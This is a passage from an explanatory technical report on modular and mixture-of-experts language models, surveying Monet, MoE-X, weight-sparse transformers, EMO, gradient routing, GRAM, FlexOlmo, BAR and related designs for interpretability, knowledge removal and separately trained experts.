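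Ordinary MoE models are therefore not clearly easier to change than dense models. They may forget a little less in further training, but anyone who edits them or removes knowledge from them has to control the routers as well as the experts. We still don't know whether that makes them harder to edit than dense models, because none of these studies made the same edits to a dense model and an MoE model trained on the same data to the same loss.

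## Can a network be trained so that its parts are separate and understandable?

Ordinary training does not reward a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model for keeping each expert to one subject, so some researchers have changed the architecture or the training to produce separate parts. Guide Labs put its layer of labelled concepts just before the output, and others have changed earlier layers. In a convincing design, people should be able to identify what each part does. Removing a part should remove one ability and little else, and the whole model should predict nearly as well as an ordinary one.

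### A quarter of a million experts per layer

If experts mix subjects because there are too few of them, one remedy is to add more. In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) gave every layer 262,144 experts, compared with 128 in Qwen3-30B-A3B. Storing that many experts separately would take too much memory. With one neuron each and vectors 2,048 entries long, they would need 1.07 billion parameters per layer.

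Monet stores 512 input halves and 512 output halves instead, and builds an expert from any pair:

Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ f(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ

Uᵢ is an input half, Vⱼ is an output half, f is the threshold function, and bᵢ and cⱼ are learned constants. Pairing 512 input halves with 512 output halves gives 262,144 experts, but with one neuron each the halves take only 2.1 million parameters. Doubling the number of halves quadruples the number of experts, so the parameter count grows with the square root of the number of experts. The router scores the two sets of halves separately and multiplies the scores to get each expert's weight.

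An expert in Monet has no weights of its own, because it shares its input half with 511 other experts and its output half with another 511. To delete one expert, a developer has to block the pairing of its two halves, because erasing either half would also damage the 511 others that use it.

The loss in performance is small. A second version, which splits each expert's neurons into left and right halves, has 4.1 billion parameters and averaged 51.1% on eight standard tests. A dense model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on the same data, averaged 52.0%.

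Park and colleagues tested separation by removing experts. In a version trained on code, they assigned experts to programming languages by their routing scores, removed one language's experts at a time, and counted the problems that the model could solve in at least one of 100 attempts:

| Language removed | Change in that language | Average change in the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Python | −30.6 points | −1.1 |
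| PHP | −26.6 | −1.1 |
| Java | −20.4 | −1.8 |
| Lua | −15.7 | −0.6 |
| C++ | −15.2 | −1.8 |
| JavaScript | −9.1 | −1.4 |

This is much better evidence of separation than anyone has found in ordinary MoE models, although some side effects were larger than average. For example, removing the Java experts lowered the model's Python score by 5.3 points.

School and university subjects separated less clearly. Removing the experts for one of 14 subjects lowered the MMLU score in that subject by 0.4 to 5.5 points and changed scores in the other subjects by at most 2.4 points. Monet models score only 32 to 40% on this test, where guessing would score 25%, so they had little knowledge to lose. The comparison with OLMoE, an ordinary MoE model, is also uneven, because none of its experts met the standard for specialising in a subject. Park and colleagues instead removed its most active expert for each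 subject.

They also removed the experts whose activity rose with the toxicity of the text. Removing 4.1% of the experts lowered the model's probability of producing toxic text from toxic prompts from 93% to 77% and didn't change its average score on the standard tests. Removing 14.4% lowered the probability to 56% and the average score by about one point.

### Experts with few active neurons

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) tried to make neurons easier to interpret rather than add more experts. Their early experiments suggested that neurons are easier to interpret when a layer has many of them and few are active at once. An MoE layer already has many neurons, but nearly all the neurons in a chosen expert are active. Their design, MoE-X, uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. In a layer that runs two experts with 2,048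 neurons each, this cut the average number of active neurons from about 4,091 to 166.

MoE-X also sends each token to the experts that should have the fewest active neurons. Counting them would mean running every expert, so the router estimates the number from the average and spread of each expert's weights:

expected active neurons = D Φ(μ/s)

D is the number of neurons in the expert, μ and s are the estimated mean and standard deviation of the neurons' inputs for this token, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If μ/s is 0, the router estimates that half the neurons will be active. If μ/s is −1, it estimates 16%, or 325 out of 2,048.

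Yang, Venhoff and colleagues trained models on written records of chess games, because the true position of the pieces is known and can serve as an answer key. Coverage measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and reconstruction measures how much of the board can be recovered from the neurons:

| Model | Prediction loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
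| Dense | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Monet | 0.210 | 0.312 | 0.528 |
| Ordinary MoE | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Monet did worse than the dense model. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues suspect that its experts can't work independently because their scores depend on each other. A chess model may not be a fair test of experts meant for general knowledge, but the result shows that having more experts does not guarantee clearer ones.

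Most of the improvement in MoE-X came from ReLU, which alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829. The new router alone raised it only to 0.740. The comparison with the dense model favours both MoE designs with eight experts, because the best detector was chosen from 16,384 neurons in those designs and from 4,096 in the dense model.

On English text, the larger MoE-X had a perplexity of 14.8, compared with 15.4 for a standard MoE model and 17.2 for GPT-2 Medium, which uses fewer parameters per token. The smaller version's neurons were about as easy to label as the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on GPT-2, and the larger version's were easier. The interpretability tests all concern neurons, so they don't show whether a whole expert has one job or could be removed without damaging the model's other abilities.

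Ternovtsii and Bilak combined the two ideas in a model where each expert is a single neuron that reads one direction in the vector and writes another. They call these experts monosemantic by construction, but most turned out to be polysemantic. An expert responds to every feature that overlaps with the direction it reads.

Ternovtsii and Bilak trained small mixture-of-experts language models on Wikipedia text alone. Their router compares tokens and experts by angle, so people can read an expert's specialty from its position. Rewriting the output direction of an expert for places cut the probability of place words by 46% and did not affect unrelated prompts. Moving the router towards an expert for time raised the probability of time words from 17% to 49%. An ordinary router allowed similar steering and had a slightly better perplexity (32.8, compared with 33.9).

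### Removing most of the connections

In the designs above, each neuron still connects to every entry of the residual stream. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, removed most of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few entries.

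The researchers, who work at OpenAI, trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components that could do it, fixing every other component at its average activity. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in dense models with the same prediction loss. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

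One circuit, with nine connections, determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark, and its core can be described completely. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark, and a second neuron is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string.

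Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this error, as did dense models of similar ability. From the same description of the circuit, they also correctly predicted that an unmatched bracket in a comment would cause an error.

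*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained one at a time, far more than in dense models.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability. At that ratio, a weight-sparse equivalent of Llama 3.1 405B would cost roughly $6 billion to $60 billion to train. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and they have not kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Instead, they hope to find patterns in small sparse models that also occur in large dense ones.

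### One pool of experts for each document

EMO (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026), which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in May 2026, keeps experts at their usual size and restricts which of them a token may use. The tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so during training they must all choose their experts from a shared pool. The router picks the pool, so nobody has to label the documents by subject. In each layer, it averages its probabilities over the document's tokens and keeps the experts with the highest averages.

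Ai2's *EMO* (2026), the announcement of the model, illustrates this with 10 experts, 2 active per token and a pool of 4. Suppose the router gives these probabilities:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 3 | Expert 5 | Expert 7 | Expert 9 | Other five together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the document | 15% | 22% | 6% | 19% | 12% | 26% |
| One token in it | 5% | 25% | 30% | 10% | 15% | 15% |

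The pool is experts 1, 3, 7 and 9. An ordinary MoE model would send this token to experts 5 and 3. EMO rules out expert 5 because it is outside the pool, and sends the token to experts 3 and 9. The four pooled experts had 55% of the token's probability between them, so expert 3's 25% becomes a weight of 25/55, or 0.45, and expert 9 gets 0.27. The document's tokens can use only 6 different pairs of experts instead of 45.

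This conflicts with load balancing, the usual penalty for sending too many tokens to a few experts. Developers often calculate that penalty over a few documents, which pushes each document's tokens to spread across all 10 experts. EMO calculates it over many documents, so a health article and an election report can use different pools as long as every expert gets a similar number of tokens overall. Training was less stable when the penalty was calculated over only a few documents.

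Pool size also matters. In shorter training runs, a model trained only with pools of 32 experts did well with 32 experts but poorly with other numbers. Wang, Bhagia and Min therefore chose a pool size at random for each document, from 8 experts up to all of them.

#### Running a quarter of the experts

The main model has 14 billion parameters and uses 1 billion per token. Each layer has 128 experts, including one that processes every token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained it on 1 trillion tokens, and also trained an ordinary MoE model with the same architecture on the same data.

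With all its experts available, EMO scored slightly lower than the ordinary model on four of five groups of tests. The largest gap was 1.9 points, on school mathematics problems (GSM8K). EMO scored 0.4 points higher on MMLU. The EMO paper describes this as matching the ordinary model, which is roughly fair, though the pools seem to lower scores slightly.

They then split the exam questions by subject, ranked the experts by how much the router used them for each subject, and deleted the rest. The table shows EMO's scores without further training:

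| Experts kept per layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8% | 18.5% | 12.0% |
| 64 | 42.5% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
| 32 | 41.4% | 17.6% | 11.7% |
| 16 | 39.9% | 16.6% | 12.2% |
| 8 | 36.1% | 14.7% | 6.9% |

EMO lost about 1 point when it kept 25% of its experts (32 per layer) and about 3 points when it kept 12.5% (16 per layer). The ordinary model lost about 10 and 15 points respectively. Guessing earns 25% on MMLU, so a loss of 15 points would remove most of what the ordinary model had learned, while EMO with 16 experts per layer lost about a sixth of its lead over guessing. By the rounded parameter counts, EMO has about 3.6 billion parameters left with 32 experts per layer and about 1.9 billion with 16.

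A single prompt containing a few worked examples was enough to choose the right experts. Small sets of experts did worse on MMLU's miscellaneous questions, scoring below small models trained from scratch. Wang, Bhagia and Min left these questions out of the averages because they don't belong to one subject. Leaving them out is reasonable for a test of specialised use, but the low scores mean that a small set of EMO's experts can't replace a small general model.

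The pools can also be added late in training. Wang, Bhagia and Min used them for only the last 50 billion tokens of an ordinary model's training, and the resulting model scored 38.8% on MMLU with 32 experts. This is closer to EMO's 41.4% than to the ordinary model's score.

#### Topics instead of grammar

Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens from 12,000 documents by the experts the router favoured, to see what the experts had learned. In the ordinary model, the groups were mostly grammatical, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. EMO's groups were topics such as health, news reports, US politics, and reviews of films and music. Nearly all the tokens of a health article fell into EMO's health group, whereas in the ordinary model they were spread across groups, with the largest share in one for possessives and definite articles.

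Part of this contrast follows from EMO's design, which forces the tokens of a document to share experts. But the design doesn't force two health articles to share experts, so the division by topic is a real finding. In both models, experts in the early layers were divided little by subject.

The deletion tests show that a small group of experts is enough for a subject, but not that the other experts lack the ability. If a developer deleted the experts for medicine, the rest might still answer medical questions fairly well. Wang, Bhagia and Min suggest switching off groups such as gambling or biomedicine to control what a model can do, but they did not test whether this works.

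### Choosing where a model learns

Gradient routing aims directly at removal. A developer reserves some parameters for a subject and lets text on that subject change only those parameters. In its simplest form, each training step becomes

θ ← θ − η m ∇L

where θ is a parameter, η is the learning rate, ∇L is the gradient for that parameter, and m is 1 if this text may change the parameter and 0 if it may not. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

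Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In a model with 0.7 billion parameters, they directed the learning from 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology texts and by 1.9 on ordinary web text, so the deletion had damaged the whole model. They repaired it with a little training on web text, then tried to restore its knowledge of virology by training it on two passages on the subject. The loss remained 0.18 above its original level on virology but only 0.03 above on web text.

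Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoided most of the damage by making the model practise without the reserved part. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology:

| Text | Parameters used to predict it | Parameters it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Only the reserved ones |
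| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Their model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles, at any given loss on other subjects. It needed about 5% more computation than an ordinary model to reach the same general loss. Restoring its biology knowledge by fine-tuning took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model that had learned biology and then had it removed by a standard method. It also took 350 steps for a model whose training data left out biology and related subjects.

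Labels always miss some of the unwanted text, so deleting the labelled text doesn't remove all of it. Gradient routing can still work, because the reserved neurons become active on unlabelled text about the subject and absorb much of what the model learns from it. Shilov and colleagues removed Spanish from a bilingual model whose training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. The remaining parameters learned only as much from those tokens as an ordinary model would learn from about 1 million. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

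*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), which covers several subjects at once. GRAM adds a small block of neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject, and a developer can switch a subject's blocks on for trusted users and off for everyone else. The label of the training text decides which block is active, so there is no learned router. The paper reports that one such model approximates five models trained on differently filtered data.

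Text on a sensitive subject always updates that subject's block, and updates the rest of the network with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability makes the model better at the subject when the block is on, but leaves more of that ability in the model when the block is off. When labels were scarce, GRAM removed abilities better than either filtering the data or training the blocks as LoRA adapters.

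### What stays shared

None of these designs separates everything, and the shared parts limit how independently anyone can change the others:

| Design | Separate parts | Shared parts | Largest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet | Pairings of half-experts | Attention, vocabulary matrices and the halves | 4.1 billion parameters |
| Weight-sparse | Small circuits | Some neurons and attention channels | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
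| EMO | Groups of experts | Attention, vocabulary matrices and one expert per layer | 14 billion |
| Shilov and colleagues | One attention head and 64 neurons per layer | Most attention and the vocabulary matrices | 254 million |
| GRAM | Extra neurons for each subject | Attention, vocabulary matrices and the main feed-forward layers | 5 billion |

Attention is the most important of these, because it determines what information reaches an expert. If a developer retrained EMO's attention along with its medical experts, every other group of experts would receive different vectors. Freezing attention would prevent this, but would limit the medical experts to the information attention already supplies. When Wang, Bhagia and Min fine-tuned 32 experts separately from the others and put them back, the full model improved, but less than the 32 experts had on their own.

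Nobody has demonstrated any of these designs in a frontier-scale model. Training EMO took about 6 × 10²¹ operations, assuming six operations per parameter per token. That is around 1/500 of what DeepSeek-V3 took in 2024. The largest GRAM model tested had 5 billion parameters, according to AE Studio, where most of the GRAM researchers work. Anthropic, which collaborated on GRAM, has not used it in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will.

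Removing a subject may also do less for safety as models get larger. Roland and colleagues compare each GRAM model with a model of the same size that never saw the sensitive data. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* notes that larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A frontier model with its biology block switched off could therefore match a model of the same size trained on filtered data and still be better at biology than a small model trained on the subject.

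## Can parts be trained separately and replaced without retraining the whole?

In all the designs above, one developer trains all the parts together. If teams could train them separately, a company could replace a model's coding expert without changing the rest, and a hospital could contribute an expert trained on its records without sharing them. This is difficult because a part trained alone adapts to the network around it, while other teams are changing their own copies of that network.

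### Branching and merging

Branch-Train-Merge, a method from 2022, copies one pretrained model several times, trains each copy on a different subject, and combines the copies. The simplest way to combine them is to average their weights, but this can fail badly once their weights have become very different. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Copies with the weights (2, 3) and (−2, −3) both multiply the input by 6, but their average is (0, 0), so the averaged network outputs zero for every input.

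Averaging the copies' predictions avoids this problem. In *FLEXOLMO*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) tested a version that gives more weight to copies that predict the prompt well. But each copy in the average has to process the whole text, and the copies can't combine their work inside the network.

Branch-Train-MiX (BTX), from 2024, turns the copies into one mixture-of-experts model. It makes each copy's feed-forward layers into an expert and averages the attention layers. The developer then adds a router and trains the whole model on all the data. Different experts can now act in different layers, but this last round of training requires all the datasets in one place.

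### FlexOlmo

FlexOlmo, which Ai2 released in July 2025, removes the joint training. Shi and colleagues started with a dense model of 7 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens of public web text. Each data owner takes this model and gives every layer two experts, both copied from the public model's feed-forward layer. The owner freezes one copy and the attention weights, and trains only the other copy and its router vector on 50 billion tokens of private data. Every owner's expert therefore learns to work with the same frozen network.

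Merging the experts involves placing them side by side and collecting their router vectors into one router. For a token with vector x, expert i gets the score rᵢ · x, where rᵢ is its router vector. Each rᵢ starts as an average of numerical summaries of the expert owner's documents, so it already points towards that kind of text.

However, each router vector has competed only with the public expert's. Nothing in the training lowers the news expert's score on a mathematics problem below the mathematics expert's. Shi and colleagues therefore add a negative constant bᵢ, so that an expert beats the public one only if

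rᵢ · x + bᵢ > r_pub · x

Suppose the public expert scores 2.0, the mathematics expert 2.6 and the news expert 2.1. Adding a constant of −0.3 to the mathematics and news scores lowers mathematics to 2.3, which is still above the public expert's score, and news to 1.8, which is below it. Owners can also pick out public texts that resemble their private ones, and the developer can use these to tune the merged router.

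The table gives average scores from a test with a public expert and experts for mathematics, code and educational text:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Best single expert (mathematics) | 42.5 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with joint training on public data only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, averaging predictions | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo with router tuning | 47.8 |
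| MoE model trained on all the data together, same computation | 46.3 |
| MoE model trained on all the data together, twice the computation | 51.5 |

The comparison puts Branch-Train-MiX at a disadvantage, because that method normally does its joint training on all the data. The frozen copy matters a great deal, since the average fell to 38.8 when the experts trained without it. Keeping the data apart also lowered the score, as the last row shows. A model that saw the same amount of data in one place scored 3.7 points higher, though it needed about twice the computation.

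Each added expert has about 4.3 billion parameters, because it duplicates only the feed-forward layers. The full FlexOlmo, with eight experts, has 37 billion parameters and uses 20 billion per token. It averaged 52.4 on a wider set of tests, while the public model averaged 42.4.

#### Withdrawing an expert

To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and router vector. No other parameters have trained on that data, so the deletion removes its influence completely. Router tuning weakens this guarantee slightly, because it adjusts all the router vectors together on texts chosen to resemble the private data. Methods for removing knowledge from ordinary MoE models do not guarantee complete removal.

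When Shi and colleagues withdrew the news expert, the model got worse at writing news articles and barely changed on other tasks. This was an easy test, because the full model had scored only 80.7 on news writing, compared with 76.0 for the public model alone. Withdrawal also removes a dataset rather than an ability, so the model may still be able to describe a news event covered in its public data. It doesn't affect copies of the expert that other people have already downloaded.

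Sharing an expert can also reveal some of the data it was trained on. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics data, gave FlexOlmo the first 32 tokens of each, and generated ten continuations of each. FlexOlmo reproduced the original text almost exactly for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 1.6% for the mathematics expert as a separate model and 0.1% for a model that had never seen the data. For sensitive records, the researchers recommend differentially private training, which mathematically limits how much any one record can affect the weights.

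### BAR

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to post-training with a method called BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route). They added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter chat model.

Each new expert trains beside an anchor expert, a frozen copy of the chat model's feed-forward layers. The new expert itself starts from the model as it was before post-training. It then goes through up to three stages, and more of the shared network becomes trainable at each one:

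| Stage | Training material | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-training | Up to 50 billion tokens of text on the subject | The new expert |
| Fine-tuning | Examples from the subject, mixed with general instructions | Also the vocabulary matrices |
| Reinforcement learning | Problems whose answers a program can check | Also attention and all other shared parameters |

The mathematics and code experts went through all three stages, while the tool-use and safety experts needed only fine-tuning. The general instructions are a form of replay. After fine-tuning, the mathematics expert scored 36.8 overall with these instructions and 25.8 without them, compared with 31.3 for the original model.

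The shared parameters now differ between the four training runs, so BAR averages them. It puts the four new experts and the anchor into one model, freezes everything except the router, and trains the router on 5% of the fine-tuning data.

Morrison and colleagues compared BAR with six alternatives on 19 benchmarks in seven categories. The overall score is the average of the seven:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety | Chat |
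|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 48.9 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 | 38.7 |
| Full retraining from mid-training onwards | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 | 43.2 |
| Repeated post-training on all subjects | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 | 43.9 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 | 36.4 |
| Continued post-training, one subject after another | 45.3 | 45.0 | 42.9 | 40.9 | 93.1 | 38.8 |
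| Averaged dense models, no mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 | 42.6 |
| Averaged dense models, after mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 5.9 |

The last row shows the (0, 0) problem in a real network. Mid-training had moved the dense copies so far apart that averaging them produced a model that barely worked.

BAR's lead over repeated post-training is less impressive because BAR used more parameters and included mid-training, which repeated post-training did not. BAR runs all five experts for every token, or about 25 billion parameters, while the retrained models are dense and use 7 billion. Full retraining is a fairer comparison, and it scored 1.4 points higher than BAR with less than a third of the parameters.

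The new experts also lowered the chat score by about 10 points, roughly twice as much as either form of retraining did. Most of that loss was already present in the separate experts, so merging was not the main cause. Mathematics results were mixed, although Morrison and colleagues report that adding experts leaves existing skills intact. As the code, tool-use and safety experts were added, the score on school problems (GSM8K) rose from 75.8 to 80.8, while the score on harder competition problems (MATH) fell from 40.0 to 31.6, so the average of the two stayed within about two points.

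#### Replacing one expert

Replacing an expert worked better than adding one. Morrison and colleagues replaced the code expert with one trained on newer data and with reinforcement learning, and retrained the router. The code score rose 16.5 points to 49.9. Adding reinforcement learning to the mathematics expert raised the mathematics score by 13.0 points. In both cases, no other category fell by more than 0.5 points.

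Replacing the code expert also affected the other experts, because reinforcement learning changes attention too. The new expert's version of attention is included in the average, so every other expert receives slightly different vectors. The results suggest that these differences were too small to do harm. Because of this averaging, BAR also loses FlexOlmo's guarantee that an expert can be fully withdrawn. Deleting the code expert would leave traces of its training in the shared parameters unless the developer averaged them again without it and retrained the router.

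### Which abilities can be isolated?

Freezing the shared layers worked for FlexOlmo, but when Ai2's researchers tried it with reinforcement learning, the reward stayed flat throughout training and the model learned nothing. *Train separately, merge together*, Ai2's announcement of BAR, explains that pretraining mostly adds knowledge, which sits largely in the feed-forward layers. Post-training changes behaviour, such as the format of answers and the pattern of reasoning, which requires changing attention and the vocabulary matrices.

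A model calls a tool by writing special tokens that it has never used before. If the vocabulary matrices stay frozen, those tokens keep meaningless vectors, and an expert inside the network can do little to compensate. The tool-use expert scored 20.3 with frozen vocabulary matrices and 46.4 with trainable ones, compared with 19.6 for a model with no tool training.

The other results don't fit the distinction between knowledge and behaviour as well. Refusing harmful requests is a behaviour, yet the safety expert reached 94.6 with attention frozen throughout. The code expert scored 49.3 before attention was unfrozen and 50.4 afterwards. Only mathematics gained much in the last stage, rising from 41.9 to 55.8. An ability therefore seems easy to isolate if the existing attention layers already supply the information the expert needs. This may be true of refusal, because the original model could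 already recognise many harmful requests. Long chains of reasoning may be harder to isolate because each step relies on attention to find the right earlier steps. Morrison and colleagues offer their explanation only as a hypothesis, and a flat reward curve doesn't show which of the frozen layers prevented improvement.

### How much does a separate update save?

Suppose a model covers five subjects, each needs one update during the year, at different times, and training one subject once takes one unit of computation. If every update reprocesses all five subjects, the year's updates take 5 × 5 = 25 units. If the experts are separate, the updates take 5 units plus five short router runs. With n subjects, the totals grow as n² and n, which is why Ai2 describes the computation needed for retraining as "effectively quadratic" and that for BAR as linear.

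BAR's five updates actually take roughly 7 to 10 units in total, rather than 5. An expert trains beside its anchor, so each token passes through 11.6 billion parameters instead of 7.3 billion. The anchor's weights aren't updated, which saves some of the usual work, so mid-training takes about 26% more computation than for a dense model. Each router run also uses 5% of the fine-tuning data for all five subjects, which is as much as a quarter of one subject's data.

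That is still far below 25, but only because the updates arrive at different times. A developer who can wait and retrain once a year uses 5 units, needs no router runs, and gets the model that scored highest in the comparison. Retraining twice a year takes 10 units, about the same as separate experts.

The saving also disappears when the shared parts have to change. Morrison and colleagues note that replacing the anchor currently requires retraining every expert. Developers replace their base models often, so this may be the most common case.

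A developer could also update the finished model without full retraining, by continuing to train it on one subject with replay. Replay adds about a third to the computation, so five updates would take around 7 units and leave a dense model. The BAR paper does not test this. The closest of its six alternatives, continued post-training, had no mid-training.

With all five experts running, the model also uses over three times as much computation per token as the dense model. If a unit is 50 billion tokens and separate training saves 17 units, the extra computation cancels the saving after the model has processed about a trillion tokens.

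### Finding the right expert

BAR would be cheaper to run if the router could pick only the experts that a token needs. The mathematics expert and its anchor scored 55.8 on mathematics as a separate model. In the merged model, the mathematics score depends on how many of the five experts run for each token:

| Experts running | Mathematics | Code | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 38.8 |
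| 3 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 36.8 |
| 4 | 55.1 | 48.5 | 48.2 |
| 5 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 49.1 |

The model can do mathematics well with two experts if the router picks the right ones. The drop from 55.8 to 23.4 therefore suggests that the router often picks the wrong ones, though averaging the shared parameters may also contribute. Running four of the five experts avoids most of these errors, but the model is then barely sparse.

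FlexOlmo's router did better. Its score on MMLU stopped improving once four of the eight experts were active. The merged model sometimes outscored every individual expert. On AGIEval, a collection of college-admission questions, it scored 45.1, while the best single expert scored 42.0. This suggests that separately trained experts can complement each other on tasks that no single dataset covers. But combining them can also lower performance. On programming tests, the merged model scored 17.2, while the code expert alone scored 21.0.

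Neither result is much evidence about tasks that need two specialties at once, such as writing a program that calls an outside tool. BAR's benchmarks test the new abilities one at a time. Eight is also a small number of experts to choose from, and the full FlexOlmo has only about 1/75 as many parameters as Kimi K3.

### Smaller experts

Each added expert also takes up memory. At two bytes per parameter, a full-size FlexOlmo expert takes 8.7 gigabytes, so a hundred would take 870 gigabytes. The Danish Foundation Models project aims to have hospitals, universities and companies contribute experts trained on data they can't share. According to Ai2's *Modular LLMs at scale* (2026), the combined model would have become too large for the project partners' machines.

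Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *FlexMoRE*, compressed the experts instead. For each weight matrix, they subtract the public expert's weights from the new expert's and keep only the strongest r terms of the difference:

Wᵢ ≈ W_public + BᵢAᵢ

This has the same form as a LoRA adapter, with r as its rank. A rank-64 expert has 93 million parameters instead of 4.33 billion. Above a rank of about 3,000, the two small matrices would together have more parameters than the full one.

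Compressing six of FlexOlmo's experts, each to its own rank, cut the model from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters. With four experts running, the average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. Experts typically scored best at a rank of about 4 on MMLU's knowledge questions, but near 3,000 on a set of hard reasoning problems. Only the mathematics expert got worse when compressed.

These results don't show that small experts keep their specialties. The six groups of tests leave out mathematics collections such as GSM8K, programming and news writing, where FlexOlmo's experts had helped most. In tests by Shi and colleagues, the experts raised the average on these same six groups by about 5 points, but raised mathematics by 40 and code by 16. Pirchert and colleagues chose a rank of 1 for the news expert because that rank did best on multiple-choice questions. Rank 1 leaves almost nothing of the expert,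 so it may do well on those questions simply because it no longer disturbs the public model. Compression also doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, since someone has to train the full-size expert first. The design allows training small experts from the start, but Pirchert and colleagues didn't try it.

### An expert for every document

Yue, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Mixture-of-Experts for Parametric Knowledge Injection*, trained a tiny expert for each of 27,613 Wikipedia passages. Another model first rewrites the passage and writes three questions and answers about it. The expert, a rank-4 LoRA adapter, is then trained on this material while the base model stays frozen. Updating a passage requires retraining only its adapter, which can be deleted to remove the passage.

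No trained router could easily keep up with such a collection, so the method uses an ordinary text search. At each step, it measures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Here p(v) is the probability of token v. If H exceeds 2, which is about the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens, the system searches the passages for words from the question and the answer so far. It then adds the adapters of the three best-matching passages to the model's weights and keeps them there until the next search.

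The adapters change only the last feed-forward layer. While a model generates text, it stores the results that attention has computed for earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. An adapter in an earlier layer would make those stored results out of date, but one after the last attention layer affects only the choice of the next token. However, attention can't use the new fact for a further step of reasoning until the model has written something.

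Yue and colleagues tested two models, of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on four collections of questions. Their method had the best or joint best result on 11 of 14 measures. On HotpotQA, where each question needs facts from several documents, the smaller model answered 18.0% of questions exactly right with their method, compared with 17.0% when the retrieved passages went into the prompt. The larger model answered 15.3% exactly right with their method and 15.7% with the passages in the prompt. With only 300 questions per collection, differences this small could easily be chance.

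Storing facts this way is also wasteful. In the smaller model, an adapter that covers all three matrices of the layer has about 123,000 parameters and takes up 246 kilobytes, while the 100 or so words of the passage it represents take up less than one kilobyte. The method also answered more slowly than putting the passages in the prompt (2.7 seconds per question, compared with 1.9) and needed nearly three times the memory. Like text search, it can also miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the question, because the passage may never activate its expert.

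### Dormant experts

The sleep framework from Google Research uses new experts to let one model keep learning. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) described it in June, and Google presented it more widely on 27 October, according to Search Engine Journal. The model contains a chain of feed-forward blocks that update at different speeds, with the fast blocks picking up recent information and the slow ones holding lasting knowledge.

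Before a fast block updates, and so overwrites what it holds, the model stops taking input and "sleeps". It switches on a small low-rank expert in the next slower block and trains only that expert, so that the model with the fast block updated still gives the same answers as before. The system then resets the temporary experts in the fast block to free their space. In a second stage, called dreaming, the model generates practice texts with a randomly chosen extra expert running in each layer, then trains on the most useful texts.

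Using only its first stage, the system was more accurate than the other methods tested on three text-classification datasets in which new categories arrived over time. Search Engine Journal reports that in another test, a model learned to translate into one new language after another and forgot almost nothing of the earlier ones. The experiments used models with up to 8 billion parameters. Google has not published how much computation a sleep phase takes.

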